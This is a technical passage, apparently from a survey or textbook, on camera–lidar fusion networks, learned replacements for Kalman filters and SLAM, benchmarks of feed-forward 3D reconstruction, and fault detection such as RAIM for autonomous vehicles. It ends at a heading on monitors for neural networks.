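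Early fusion merges raw data. For example, software can project every lidar point into the camera image and attach the colour of the pixel it lands on. In *BEVFusion*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) argue that such methods waste most of the image, because less than 5% of the camera's information coincides with a point from a 32-beam lidar. The alternative of adding lidar distances to the image distorts the geometry, because neighbouring pixels may show objects that are far apart, such as a pedestrian and a wall 30 m behind her.

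Feature-level fusion merges the sensors' features, which are the lists of numbers that a network computes for each part of its input on the way to a detection. Each sensor has its own network for computing features, and a shared network turns the merged features into bounding boxes.

Fusing sensors inside a neural network allows weak evidence from two sensors to add up. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a pedestrian is at some spot. The camera picks up a faint shape there and the lidar picks up a few points, and each clue is five times as likely if a pedestrian is present than if not. Either clue alone raises the probability to 36%. If each sensor has its own detector that reports only objects above 50%, neither detector reports a pedestrian, and late fusion has nothing to combine. Together, the clues raise the probability to 74% if the sensors' errors are independent. A late-fusion system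 could lower its thresholds, but it would then have to filter out many more false detections.

### Camera and lidar on one overhead grid

BEVFusion, the design by Liu and colleagues, became a standard starting point for later work. It merges the sensors on a grid that represents the road from above (BEV stands for bird's-eye view):

1. An image network converts each of six camera images into a map of 32 × 88 feature lists.
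2. For every position in this map, the network estimates the probability of 118 possible distances between 1 and 60 m, because a single image does not fix the distance.
3. The software places a copy of the features at each of these distances along the line of sight, scaled by its probability. This produces about 2 million points per frame.
4. It combines all points that fall into the same grid cell, whatever their height. A cell is typically 0.4 m wide.
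5. A second network computes features from the lidar points and flattens them onto the same grid.
6. The software joins the two feature lists in each cell, and further layers combine each cell with its neighbours.
7. The output layers mark the probable centres of objects and estimate their size, heading and velocity.

If the camera network gives a van a 70% chance of being at 40 m and a 30% chance of being at 50 m, the van's features appear in both places. Lidar points at 50 m can then shift the final estimate to 50 m, even though the camera network gave 40 m the higher probability.

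The conversion from image to grid originally took more than 500 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues cut it to 12 milliseconds, partly by calculating in advance which cell each camera point belongs to. This works because the cameras are fixed to the car, but the stored cell assignments are correct only while the geometric calibration is accurate.

On nuScenes, BEVFusion achieved a mean average precision (mAP) of 33.3 with cameras alone, 57.6 with lidar alone and 66.4 with both. This metric rewards finding real objects and penalises false detections. It averages over ten object classes and four limits on position error, from 0.5 to 4 m, and a perfect detector would score 100. In rain, BEVFusion scored 69.9, compared with 59.2 for an established lidar detector.

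### What the network gives up

Unlike a Kalman filter, BEVFusion has no model of what each sensor should read or how large its errors are. Nothing in the network predicts what the camera features in a cell should be, so there is no innovation to test. The influence of each sensor depends on weights that the network learned from recordings in which both sensors usually worked. If the sensors disagree, those weights determine the output, and there is no explicit rule for resolving the conflict.

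A tracker can still gate the fused boxes. But when a box fails the test, the innovation does not show which sensor caused the error, and the tracker has no separate lidar box to fall back on. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting weakness as leakage, where features from a faulty sensor distort the shared grid.

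### Training with missing sensors

The simplest robustness test removes one sensor. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, found that BEVFusion's score fell from 68.5 to 0.2 without lidar, although all six cameras still worked. A camera-only version of the network can score 33.3, so the images contained usable evidence, but the shared layers had never learned to detect objects without lidar features.

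The usual remedy is to switch sensors off at random during training. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) retrains the shared part of BEVFusion in this way. It averages the two grids if both sensors work and otherwise passes on the remaining one. Training used every sample three times, once with both sensors, once with lidar only and once with cameras only. The table compares its mAP with those of the original BEVFusion and UniBEV, an earlier design for missing sensors.

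| Sensors available | BEVFusion | SB-BEVFusion | UniBEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 66.9 | 67.4 | 64.2 |
| Lidar only | 56.4 | 64.5 | 58.2 |
| Cameras only | 1.1 | 20.0 | 35.0 |

The training recovered most of the performance lost when cameras were missing, and did not reduce performance when both sensors worked. It recovered much less when lidar was missing, a case in which UniBEV did far better. This may be because Essl and colleagues left the camera network unchanged, so it could not adapt to working alone.

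Training with missing sensors helped little against degraded sensor data. Essl and colleagues also tested five kinds of degradation, including fog, motion blur and misalignment. On average, BEVFusion kept 75% of its score on clean data, and the version retrained with missing sensors kept 77%. The score here is a composite that also counts errors in size, heading and speed.

### Choosing a sensor for each object

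Park and colleagues' own design, MoME, has three decoders, the parts of a network that turn features into boxes. One uses camera features, one lidar features and one both. The network handles each candidate object separately:

1. It starts with a candidate position in space and finds the corresponding places in the camera images and the lidar grid.
2. A small network, the router, examines the features in a window around each of these places.
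3. The router outputs a probability for each decoder, and the candidate goes to the most probable one.
4. That decoder produces the box and the class.

Park and colleagues first train the decoders with all sensors on. They then freeze the decoders and train the router, removing the lidar in a third of the samples and the cameras in another third. The router's correct choice is the decoder that uses exactly the sensors still on.

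Without lidar, MoME scored 42.5 and BEVFusion 0.2. CMT, an older network with a single decoder that also trained with missing sensors, scored 38.3. Most of MoME's improvement over BEVFusion therefore probably comes from that training, although CMT's architecture also differs from BEVFusion's. The router helped more when the lidar covered only the 120° ahead of the car, because the best decoder then depends on where the object is. In that test, MoME scored 50.6, CMT 43.9 and BEVFusion 22.0.

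Many studies summarise robustness as the score under a fault divided by the clean score. This ratio can mislead because it also rises when the clean score falls. When Park and colleagues removed the router and used the decoder with the highest confidence instead, the ratio rose to 113%, but only because the clean score had fallen sharply to 33.4.

The router's training labels record which sensor the training program switched off, not which sensor would have given the better box, and its choices reflect this. With the cameras removed, it sent every candidate to the lidar decoder. In simulated fog and in real night recordings, it sent 99% of candidates to the decoder that uses both sensors, slightly more than in clear conditions. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, had instead trained a monitor for each sensor to predict whether detection would succeed. Weighting the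 sensors by these predictions improved an existing detector by 4.6%.

The newest router, in *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026), also takes the weather into account. *SARFusion* keeps the three decoders but adds a summary of the whole scene, which the network learns by matching sensor data to short written descriptions of the conditions. Zhao and colleagues also train the router on degraded data as well as missing data, and report a score of 69.2 in simulated fog, 7.8 points above the best competitor in their comparison. That comparison leaves out MoME, for which Park and colleagues report 67.9, so the advance in fog is closer to 1.3 points. Zhao and colleagues measured the scene summary's contribution only on clean data, where it added 0.3 points.

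### Sensors that deliver bad data

A faulty sensor that keeps sending data can do more harm than a missing one. Dong and colleagues tested several detectors on the same nuScenes scenes with severe simulated faults. The last row of the table shows their own addition to BEVFusion, the Post Fusion Stabilizer (PFS).

| Detector | No fault | All cameras removed | Water on the lenses | Very dark images | Lidar misaligned by 2° and 0.2 m |
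|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 69.2 | 62.6 | 60.0 | 58.8 | 46.8 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 62.0 | 58.9 | 55.4 | 50.1 |
| MoME | 72.1 | 63.8 | 50.7 | 44.6 | 52.6 |
| BEVFusion with PFS | 69.5 | 63.8 | 63.6 | 63.2 | 47.5 |

In the first three rows, dark images and wet lenses lowered the score more than removing the cameras did. MoME was affected most, losing 8 points without images and 27 with very dark ones. Its lidar decoder could have handled the dark scenes well, but the router had learned to detect missing cameras, not bad images.

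Faulty lidar data can do the same kind of damage. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) found in *Repair Before You Fuse* that MoME scored 42.4 without lidar but only 10.8 with simulated crosstalk, in which a lidar picks up stray signals. A drop this large is not typical. In published tests with a different mix of severities, BEVFusion lost only about one point to crosstalk.

PFS is a small network added between the merged grid and the output layers of an already trained detector, which stays unchanged. It estimates a reliability between 0 and 1 for each cell and uses these estimates to determine where to correct the features. It is trained to predict reliability as the share of a cell's lidar points that survived a simulated fault. With PFS, BEVFusion scored about the same with dark images as with no images, so it had largely learned to ignore the dark ones.

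PFS was trained on the same kinds of fault as those in the table. These did not include fog, although the simulated rain included some haze. In fog, PFS raised BEVFusion's score from 54.1 to 67.9. Thai and colleagues instead correct each sensor's features before merging them. This raised an older detector's average score over 20 kinds of fault from 73.7 to 77.0, on a different scale that counts only cars. MoME gained one point, and crosstalk remained a severe problem, with a score of 16.3.

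Misalignment is harder to repair because each sensor's data look normal on their own, and only the relation between them is wrong. At 50 m, a rotation of 2° moves lidar points by about four grid cells, so the camera and lidar features of one car end up in different cells. In the table, the three original detectors lost about 20 points each, and PFS recovered less than one of the 22 points that BEVFusion lost. Some of this loss would occur without fusion, because a rotated lidar would also misplace the boxes of a lidar-only detector. In a late-fusion system, a filter could estimate the misalignment by comparing the camera's boxes with the lidar's.

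### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and relies on cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, defended this choice on X in August 2025, after the head of Uber said that all of Uber's partners combined cameras, radar and lidar. Musk wrote that lidar and radar reduce safety through "sensor contention", and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He added that Tesla had switched off its radars to increase safety, but gave no figures (post reproduced in Teslarati and Electrek, 2025).

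Tesla also argues that cameras are cheap enough for every car, so it can collect more training data than any company with a lidar fleet, as SentiSense's *Tesla Faces Challenges with Its Camera-Based Autonomous Driving Strategy* explains. Musk wrote that Waymo's cars could not drive on highways because of sensor contention. Futurism countered that Waymo had been testing them on highways in Phoenix since 2024, though with an employee at the wheel and no paying passengers.

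Waymo argues that sensors with different physical weaknesses compensate for one another. According to SentiSense, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said in August 2026 that darkness, glare and dust degrade cameras, that radar penetrates fog, rain and snow, and that a single leaf on a lens can stop a camera-only car. He said camera-only driving can work but reaches its safety limit too early. A year earlier, Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai had shown a conference two recordings in which lidar detected pedestrians about to step into the road before the cameras did (*Tesla LiDAR stance accelerates NHTSA investigation into FSD*, 2026). Waymo chose these recordings, and they show that lidar can detect pedestrians first but not how often it does.

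Musk's question has a clear answer in a filter, which weights each sensor according to its stated uncertainty. Disagreement between sensors is also useful because it can expose a bias, such as the camera's 19 m error on the lorry. That error would remain if the second sensor were removed, but there would be no disagreement to expose it.

Musk's argument is stronger for networks that merge features. MoME scored 19 points lower with dark images than with no images, which is a case of one sensor's data interfering with the use of another's. But the bad data here came from the camera, and Dong and colleagues' results suggest that training can prevent most of the damage.

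Tests in simulated weather support Waymo's argument. The table gives the mAP of a camera-only detector (BEVFormer), a lidar-only detector (CenterPoint) and two detectors that use both sensors. Park and colleagues report the weather scores for the first three.

| Detector | Sensors | Clear | Fog | Snow | Strong sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | cameras | 41.6 | 32.8 | 5.7 | 41.7 |
| CenterPoint | lidar | 59.3 | 43.8 | 55.9 | 54.2 |
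| MoME | both | 71.2 | 67.9 | 63.5 | 65.2 |
| SARFusion | both | 71.1 | 69.2 | 64.8 | 68.3 |

The detectors that use both sensors lead in every column. In snow they keep most of their accuracy, while the camera-only detector finds almost nothing. Part of their lead comes from their newer architecture. The simulation also determines how much each sensor degrades, so the snow result does not show how often real snow makes a camera unusable.

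The camera scores are weak evidence about Tesla, because these networks learned from 700 scenes of 20 seconds each, less than four hours of driving. Far more data should reduce a camera network's model uncertainty, but it cannot recover contrast that the camera never recorded, and this noise uncertainty is the main difference between the two sides. Musk said in October 2026 that hard-to-see pets limit Tesla's robotaxis at night (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). The open federal inquiry into Tesla's handling of poor visibility concerns the same weakness. A camera-only car could still be safe in such conditions if it reliably recognised them and slowed down or stopped, but it would then be available less often.

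Crash rates cannot settle the question, because Waymo's and Tesla's fleets differ in much more than their sensors. Waymo drove about seven times as many miles a week as Tesla's robotaxis in October 2026 (Lambert, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, 2026), and the companies serve different areas. Tesla's Austin service began with safety monitors in the cars (Asterisk, *Seeing Like a Sedan*), and a monitor can prevent crashes that the software would have caused. The companies also use different planning software and training data.

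Even the hours of service can distort the comparison. Suppose two identical fleets each have one crash per million miles by day and three by night. If one drives 30% of its miles at night and the other drives only by day, their overall rates are 1.6 and 1.0, so the daytime fleet looks almost 40% safer even though both use the same sensors.

A fair test would train the same software with and without lidar and radar, run both versions on the same recorded drives, and count the hazards each missed or found too late. Waymo's recordings would allow this, but its cameras and training data differ from Tesla's, so the result would measure what lidar and radar add to Waymo's system, not how good a camera-only system can become.

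## Learned replacements for the filter and the map builder

Fusion networks like BEVFusion change the tracker's input but leave the tracker in place. Other networks replace part or all of the estimator. The table orders these designs by how much of the classical method they keep.

| The network supplies | A fixed rule still computes | Covariance of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise levels or a motion model | Gain, estimate and covariance | Yes, from the filter |
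| The Kalman gain | Prediction and correction | Only under extra conditions |
| Matches between images | Camera poses and depths, by least squares | Only if the match weights have the right scale |
| Camera poses and 3D points | Nothing within one group of images | Usually a confidence per pixel and nothing for the poses |

### A learned part inside the filter

In the mildest designs, a network supplies one input to an ordinary filter, such as the measurement covariance R or the motion model. *AI-Aided Kalman Filters* (2024) describes an even smaller change, in which the network sets a scaling parameter that designers of some filters, such as the unscented Kalman filter, normally set by hand. The filter still computes its gain from covariances, so gating and the normalised innovation squared (NIS) remain available. But a learned motion model needs a Q that describes the network's own errors,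 which are unlikely to be independent from one step to the next.

Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues (2021), in *KalmanNet*, let a network choose the gain itself. The filter then needs neither Q nor R:

1. Predict the next state and the next reading with an approximate motion model.
2. Compute the innovation ν.
3. Feed recent changes in the readings and in the estimates to a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps. It outputs the gain K.
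4. Correct the estimate in the usual way, μ = μ⁻ + Kν.

The training program compares the estimates with the true states, so nobody has to supply the correct gain. According to *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026), the network is recurrent because its memory can implicitly track something like a covariance. In numerical tests, Revach and colleagues' filter beat classical filters on non-linear problems and when the motion model was wrong.

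KalmanNet outputs neither the covariance Σ of its estimate nor the covariance S of the innovation. In the example of the car rolling towards a queue, the prediction is 10 m and a false lidar reading is 30 m. An ordinary filter computes S = 5 m² and an NIS of 80, and its gate rejects the reading. KalmanNet has the same innovation of 20 m but no S to compare it with. If the training data contained false echoes, the network may have learned to output a small gain after such a jump, but otherwise nothing stops it from following the echo.

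*Uncertainty in Data-Driven Kalman Filtering for Partially Known State-Space Models* (2021) shows that the covariance can sometimes be recovered from the gain. When there is one unknown and the sensor measures it directly, the filter equations reduce to Σ = K·R. For the lidar in the example, this gives 0.8 · 1 = 0.8 m², as in the ordinary filter. But the engineer must know R after all, and the sensor must measure at least as many quantities as the state contains, which excludes a tracker that measures position and infers speed.

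The formula also assumes that the gain is optimal. If the network wrongly outputs K = 0.05, the formula gives a variance of 0.05 m², but the true variance is 0.95² · 4 + 0.05² · 1 = 3.6 m². The formula would therefore make an estimate look almost certain when the network has given a good sensor almost no weight.

Several successors try to restore the covariance. According to *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (2026), Split-KalmanNet trains two networks to stand in for the state and innovation covariances. *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) argues that a covariance from two such networks may be invalid, with negative variances, and that a later remedy requires the balance between accuracy and consistency to be set by hand. The Joseph form of the covariance update is valid for any gain, but it needs Q and R, or networks that supply them. *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics*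 instead learns the motion model as well as the gain, keeping only the Kalman filter's alternation between prediction and correction.

### Learned weights within fixed bounds

A learned gain has no natural limit. If K is 3 and the innovation is 2 m, the estimate moves 6 m, far past the reading. Schmidt, Stumpp and colleagues, in *Deep Sensor Fusion with Constraint Safety Bounds for High Precision Localization*, confine the network's influence with a closed-form rule. Their car has several estimates of its own position, for example from satellite positioning, odometry, and lane markings matched to a map. The fusion takes three steps:

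1. A network reads data about the driving situation, such as speed, acceleration and the number of vehicles nearby, and outputs a trust score t for each estimate.
2. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, w = exp(t) / Σ exp(t). All weights are positive and they add up to 1.
3. The fused position is the weighted average of the estimates. One version adds a correction for constant offsets, which must stay within a fixed limit.

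Suppose the estimates are 10.0, 10.4 and 13.0 m and the scores are 2, 1 and 0. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the result is 10.4 m. Whatever the network outputs, the result stays between 10.0 and 13.0 m. If a correction of up to 0.2 m is allowed, the range becomes 9.8 to 13.2 m. These limits follow from arithmetic, so they also hold in situations unlike the training data.

The guarantee limits how far the fused position can be from the input estimates, but not how far it can be from the true position. If satellite positioning is off by 30 m, the permitted range is about 30 m wide, and bad weights can put the estimated position at the wrong end of it. If all the estimates share a bias, the true position may lie outside the range. Schmidt and colleagues assume that every input meets a safety standard and explicitly exclude sensor failure. A plain average has the same guarantee,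 so the network's benefit is greater accuracy. The method does not output a covariance.

The bounds can also reduce accuracy. For two estimates with variances of 1 and 4 m² and a correlation of 0.8, the best weights are 1.33 and −0.33, which give a variance of 0.8 m². If the weights cannot be negative, the lowest possible variance is 1 m², obtained by using the first estimate alone.

Schmidt and colleagues tested the method on 11 km of German motorway. It was more accurate in the direction of travel than every other method they tried, including a simple Kalman filter and networks without bounds. Three unbounded methods were more accurate sideways. The weather hardly varied during the recordings, so the test provides little evidence of how the method performs in the unusual conditions the bounds are intended for.

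### Networks that reconstruct the scene

Map builders have changed in a similar way. DROID-SLAM, which Zachary Teed and Jia Deng presented in 2021, uses a network for the front end of SLAM but keeps least-squares optimisation for the back end. For pairs of video frames, the network predicts where each point of one image reappears in the other and how much weight to give that match. The optimiser then adjusts the camera poses and depths to fit the weighted matches, the network revises the matches using the new geometry, and the cycle repeats.

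Other networks used no explicit geometry. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Deep Learning for Localization and Mapping*, describe DeepVO, which took successive frames and output the motion between them. On the KITTI drives it was more accurate than classical single-camera odometry without loop closure. It had learned the usual scale of street scenes, so it also gave distances in metres, which a single moving camera cannot measure. Its training loss was the squared error of its motion estimates, so it learned no covariance.

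DUSt3R (2024) extended this approach from motion to the whole scene. It takes two images from uncalibrated cameras and outputs a 3D point for every pixel, with both images' points in one coordinate system. VGGT (2025) outputs camera poses, depths and 3D points for up to hundreds of images. Engineers call such networks feed-forward because they compute everything in one pass, without an iterative solver. *Efficient Feature-Free Initialization for Monocular Visual-Inertial Systems Using a Feed-Forward 3D Model* (2026) notes that these networks typically leave the overall scale undetermined, and that those that do predict scale in metres remain prone to scale drift over long distances.

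Many of these networks compare all images with one another, so their memory use grows with the square of the input length. SLAM systems such as VGGT-Long and Pi-Long therefore cut a video into overlapping windows, run the network on each, and align neighbouring windows through the frames they share. Each alignment has seven unknowns: three for rotation, three for translation and one for scale. Some systems also add loop closures and solve a pose graph, so they still use a factor graph, but with factors that come from a network. Keeping the scale consistent between windows is still difficult, according to *HyVGGT-VO* (2026). If every alignment has an independent scale error of 1%, the typical scale error after 100 windows is 10%.

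*World SLAM Model* (Qin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also merges navigation into the network. The network estimates pose and depth from the camera images, generates the frames the robot would see on the way to its goal, and infers a path from those frames. As new images arrive, it re-estimates the latest group of frames but, unlike a factor graph, it never changes a completed group.

### SpatialArena and SpatialBench

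Published results for these models are hard to compare because papers use different frames, resolutions and scoring rules. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested 52 models under one set of rules in *Spatial Arena*. Their benchmark, SpatialArena, covers 23 public datasets and 30 large scenes that they recorded with a handheld lidar and three cameras.

Depth estimation from a single image has nearly stopped improving on the public data, where the best relative error fell only from 5.5% to 4.9% in two years. Errors were three to four times as high on the new scenes, partly because of the viewpoint. Two of the three cameras were tilted, and the models' errors for these were about twice as large as for the upright camera in the same scenes. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the ground being at the bottom of the image, as it nearly always is in the training data.

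All ten closely examined models also placed structures beyond 20 m too near. The smallest average shortfall was about 16%, which would place a wall 50 m away at 42 m. This error would be a bias for a filter, and video did not remove it.

The way camera paths are scored can hide failures. Most models output no absolute scale or position, so the evaluator first shifts, rotates and rescales the estimated path to fit the true one. The standard method fits all frames by least squares, which lets badly wrong frames pull the fit towards them. Suppose the first six of ten positions are correct and the last four are 10 m too far to one side. The root-mean-square error is 6.3 m, but it drops to 4.9 m if the path is first shifted sideways to fit. Rotation and rescaling can make the effect larger, and Chen and colleagues found that the standard fit understated the error of failing methods by a factor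 of up to 2.6.

The paper's own results use a more robust fit. On short indoor recordings, 14 feed-forward models drifted by at most 18% of the path length, but on the paper's new short recordings they drifted by 42–221%. The number of frames was similar, but the camera moved 0.55 m between frames in the new recordings instead of 0.10 m, so successive images overlapped less. The models' ranking on public short recordings had almost no correlation (0.07) with their ranking on the new ones.

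Only systems built for long sequences could process the longest recordings, which include the KITTI drives, with a median length of 1.7 km. The smallest average position error on each of the four sets of long recordings ranged from 5.5 to 30 m. The 30 m must be for KITTI, since the best results on the other three sets were 5.5, 13.1 and 16.5 m. The lowest drift on each set was between 9.8% and 27% of the path length. These figures understate the error in real use, because the fit corrects the overall scale using the true path, which a vehicle does not have.

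Some failures raised no error. On the long Oxford Spires recordings, VGGT-SLAM returned poses for only 2% of the frames. Chen and colleagues write that none of these models estimates its own reliability, so other software cannot tell failed outputs from valid ones.

Extra information did not always help. When one version of the network Depth Anything 3 was given the true camera poses, its reconstruction score fell from 0.67 to 0.22 out of 1. With the same kind of help, MapAnything improved from 0.26 to 0.75 on one dataset. An extra measurement cannot make a Kalman filter with correct covariances less accurate on average, but nothing in these networks enforces that property.

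*SpatialBench* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 model variants on 546 scenes from 19 datasets, running each scene with different numbers of images to separate the effect of scene difficulty from that of input length. Models that compare all images at once were the most accurate for a given input, while those with limited memory could process long videos but were somewhat less accurate. This agrees with SpatialArena, where models that compare all images at once led on short inputs but could not run on the longest ones.

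Unfamiliar viewpoints also caused failures in both benchmarks. In SpatialBench, the weakest results came from cameras on people's heads and robots' wrists. Peng and colleagues trained a model on 5.5 million frames from such cameras. Its depth score was 47% better than that of the largest Depth Anything 3 model with few images and 59% better with more, so much of the error was model uncertainty.

### Learned reconstruction against classical SLAM

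Neither benchmark includes a classical visual-inertial or lidar SLAM system. *Dynamic Visual SLAM using a General 3D Prior* (2025) states that feed-forward models cope with moving objects but drift on long sequences and are less stable than classical visual SLAM. The older figure for good camera-and-IMU odometry is a drift below 0.5% of the distance travelled, compared with 9.8% or more in SpatialArena. But the recordings and the definitions of drift differ, and the classical systems had an extra sensor.

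Tests with images alone cannot show which approach is better for a vehicle. An IMU measures the direction of gravity and, with enough acceleration, reveals the scale. The learned models lack both, so adding an IMU might help them considerably. Chen and colleagues took the reference poses for their own scenes from lidar SLAM and refined them with a large least-squares adjustment. That choice reflects trust in lidar SLAM but does not measure its error. Settling the question would require giving both kinds of system the same sensors on the same long drives, and checking their covariances as well as their paths.

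### Confidence outputs as covariances

Most feed-forward models output a confidence for each pixel, but *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) points out that they output no uncertainty for the camera poses. *Trust It or Not* (2026) notes that the confidences of DUSt3R and its successor MASt3R are not variances.

They are not arbitrary numbers either. Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, start from the training loss of the DUSt3R family, which for each pixel is:

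L = C·e − α log C

Here e is the distance between the predicted and the true point, C is the confidence and α is a constant. A higher C gives the error more weight in the loss, while the second term lowers the loss as C grows. Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives C = α/e. The network has no access to the error of an individual pixel, so its optimal C is α divided by the average error of similar pixels. The confidence therefore implies an average error of α/C. With α = 0.2, a confidence of 10 would mean an average error of 0.02. Training usually divides all coordinates by the mean distance of the scene's points, so 0.02 means 2% of that distance, not 2 cm.

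Deng and colleagues compared this stated error with the real one for seven models on 13 datasets, using almost 28 billion pixels. The confidences ranked errors fairly well, with a median rank correlation of 0.43 within an image. But the stated error was typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, and nearly always too small. An error understated by that factor makes the variance 5.8 times too small. Intervals that should have contained 90% of the true points contained 57%. The understatement was worst where confidence was highest, so an estimator that used these values would overweight the most confident pixels the most. *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT* (Hillemann and colleagues, 2026) had already reported overconfident depths, but it used one dataset and didn't measure the size of the effect.

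More training does not fix this overconfidence. Deng and colleagues trained a new confidence output for DUSt3R, which was calibrated on the training frames but overconfident on others. StreamVGGT was trained to imitate another network. Its confidence matched its distance from that network's output, but its distance from the true points was 2.2 times larger than its confidence implied.

A correction with two constants, one for the overall size of the stated error and one for how fast it grows, reduced the typical factor from 2.4 to 1.35 on datasets not used to fit them. When Deng and colleagues fitted the constants on other scenes of the same dataset, the factor fell to 1.11. Even then, only a third of the scenes had coverage within five percentage points of the target. The models' errors vary between scenes in ways that their confidence does not reflect.

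*FoundationCov* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) freezes the reconstruction network and adds small networks that read its internal features. Trained with the Gaussian likelihood loss, these predict a variance for each depth, a covariance for the focal length, and a full 6 × 6 covariance for the relative pose of any two frames. On datasets outside the training set, the median normalised squared error per component, which should be 1, was between 0.54 and 2.44 for three reconstruction networks. The predicted standard deviations were therefore typically within a factor of 1.6 of the real errors.

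The covariances made a large difference to loop closure. Li and colleagues built pose graphs from the relative poses of VGGT-Ω, a 2026 successor of VGGT, and changed only the weights. The table gives the average position error in metres on four sets of recordings:

| Weights in the pose graph | EuRoC | Aria | ScaRF | Oxford Spires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loop closures | 0.35 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 11.2 |
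| All equal | 0.32 | 2.06 | 0.52 | 15.0 |
| From the network's confidence | 0.32 | 2.04 | 0.52 | 18.9 |
| From predicted covariances | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1.9 |

With equal or confidence-based weights, loop closures made the path worse on two of the four sets. Confidence-based weights were hardly better than equal ones, probably because confidence describes points in an image, while the graph needs the error of a pose.

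Li and colleagues also put their covariances into two complete SLAM systems, one that uses only images and one that adds an IMU. The path error fell by an average of 45% without any retuning. One combination, VGGT with the IMU, still failed on Oxford Spires with either set of weights.

These results concern the accuracy of the paths. Li and colleagues checked the calibration of individual predictions but did not compute the normalised estimation error squared (NEES) of the final trajectories. Their error model has a mean of zero, whereas SpatialArena found that distant structures consistently appear too near. The model also omits correlations between pixels and between pairs of frames, although a single network pass produces the predictions for all the pixels in a window. If 10,000 depth errors had equal variance and a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, the stated variance of their average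 would be a thousand times too small.

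## Detecting failed sensors and networks, and bounding the error

A covariance describes the errors of a sensor or network that is working as its designers expected. It does not account for a satellite with a faulty clock, a lens covered in mud or a network given a kind of input that was missing from its training data. A vehicle needs other ways to detect such faults, and a bound on the error that can build up before it detects them.

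### Surplus measurements

Take the lorry that a camera places at 50 m, although it is about 69 m away. A car with only this camera cannot discover the mistake, because a single reading of a single unknown has nothing to disagree with. If a lidar reports 69.4 m, at least one of the two readings must be wrong, but the car cannot tell which. A radar reading of 68.6 m then points to the camera. With a standard deviation of 1 m for each sensor, the calculation goes like this:

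1. Average the three readings, which gives 62.7 m, and add up the squared deviations from the average. The sum is 241 m².
2. Compare the sum with a threshold. Without a fault it follows the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, because the average uses up one of the three, and it exceeds 13.8 only once in a thousand cases. Something is therefore wrong.
3. Leave out each reading in turn and test the remaining pair, for which the threshold is 10.8.

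| Reading left out | Remaining readings | Sum of squares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 69.4 and 68.6 m | 0.3 | passes |
| Lidar | 50 and 68.6 m | 173 | fails |
| Radar | 50 and 69.4 m | 188 | fails |

If only one sensor has failed, one measurement more than the number of unknowns is enough to detect the fault, and a total of two extra measurements is enough to identify the failed sensor. But if a lidar and a radar shared an error, a system comparing them with a camera would discard the camera's correct reading.

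Comparing two readings often misses small faults. If one false alarm is allowed per thousand tests, the threshold for the difference between the readings is 4.65 m. At that threshold, the test detects a 3 m fault only 12% of the time, and a fault must reach 9 m to be detected 99.9% of the time.

Aircraft receivers apply the same idea to satellites in receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A position fix has four unknowns, the three coordinates and the clock error, so measurements from four satellites normally fit perfectly even when they are wrong. A fifth satellite lets the receiver detect a fault, and a sixth lets it identify which satellite to exclude. The receiver computes its position, predicts its distance to every satellite, and tests the squared differences between the predicted and measured distances.

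How well this test works depends on where the satellites are. If only one is in the western sky, the east–west coordinate relies heavily on it, and an error in its signal mostly shifts the calculated position instead of making the measurements disagree. Receivers therefore calculate how large a position error each satellite could cause without failing the test, and use the largest as the error bound.

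Classical RAIM also assumes that no more than one satellite is faulty, but between tall buildings several signals may be reflected at once. Spoofing, the deliberate transmission of false signals, can be even harder to detect because the signals may all be consistent with the same wrong position. Sansoni and Tosetti describe how an aircraft's inertial system can go far off course when software keeps adjusting it to match false positions, and they cite safety bulletins on such events from the European aviation regulator. Detecting false signals that are consistent with one another requires a source of data that does not depend on them.

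### Slow drift

Wheel odometry is one such source. A filter that predicts the car's position from odometry compares every satellite position with that prediction, and the normalised innovation squared (NIS) is large when the satellite position jumps suddenly. Suppose satellite positions arrive ten times a second with a standard deviation of 1 m, and odometry adds a variance of 0.01 m² between readings. The filter's gain settles at 0.095 and its stated standard deviation at 0.31 m. A jump of 30 m then gives an NIS of 814, and the gate rejects it.

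If the same 30 m error builds up over a minute, by 5 cm per reading, the filter follows it. The estimate trails the false positions by only about half a metre, so the NIS averages 1.25 instead of 1, and a 95% gate rejects 8% of the readings instead of 5%. After a minute the estimate is wrong by more than 29 m, but the filter still reports a standard deviation of 0.31 m.

When correct positions return, they differ from the estimate by about 30 m, so the gate now rejects them. Because the filter assumes its odometry has little error, its variance grows so slowly that the gate would keep rejecting them for about half an hour.

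Averaging the innovations over time reveals drift that no single test would catch. In this example, the mean of 100 innovations lies five standard deviations from zero, so a monitor could raise an alarm after 10 seconds, when the position is off by 5 m. A drift ten times slower needs 10,000 readings, or 17 minutes, to stand out as clearly, and by then the error has reached 50 m. The slower drift is also ambiguous, because at a speed of 10 m/s a 0.5% error in the wheel odometry would cause the same 0.05 m/s mismatch.

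Running a second filter that does not use satellite data can remedy both problems. Its error grows over time, reaching a standard deviation of 2.5 m after a minute in the example, but satellite faults cannot affect this filter. If the two estimates are 30 m apart, the software can discard the main filter's estimate and restart from the second filter's instead of waiting for the gate to open.

### Monitors for neural networks

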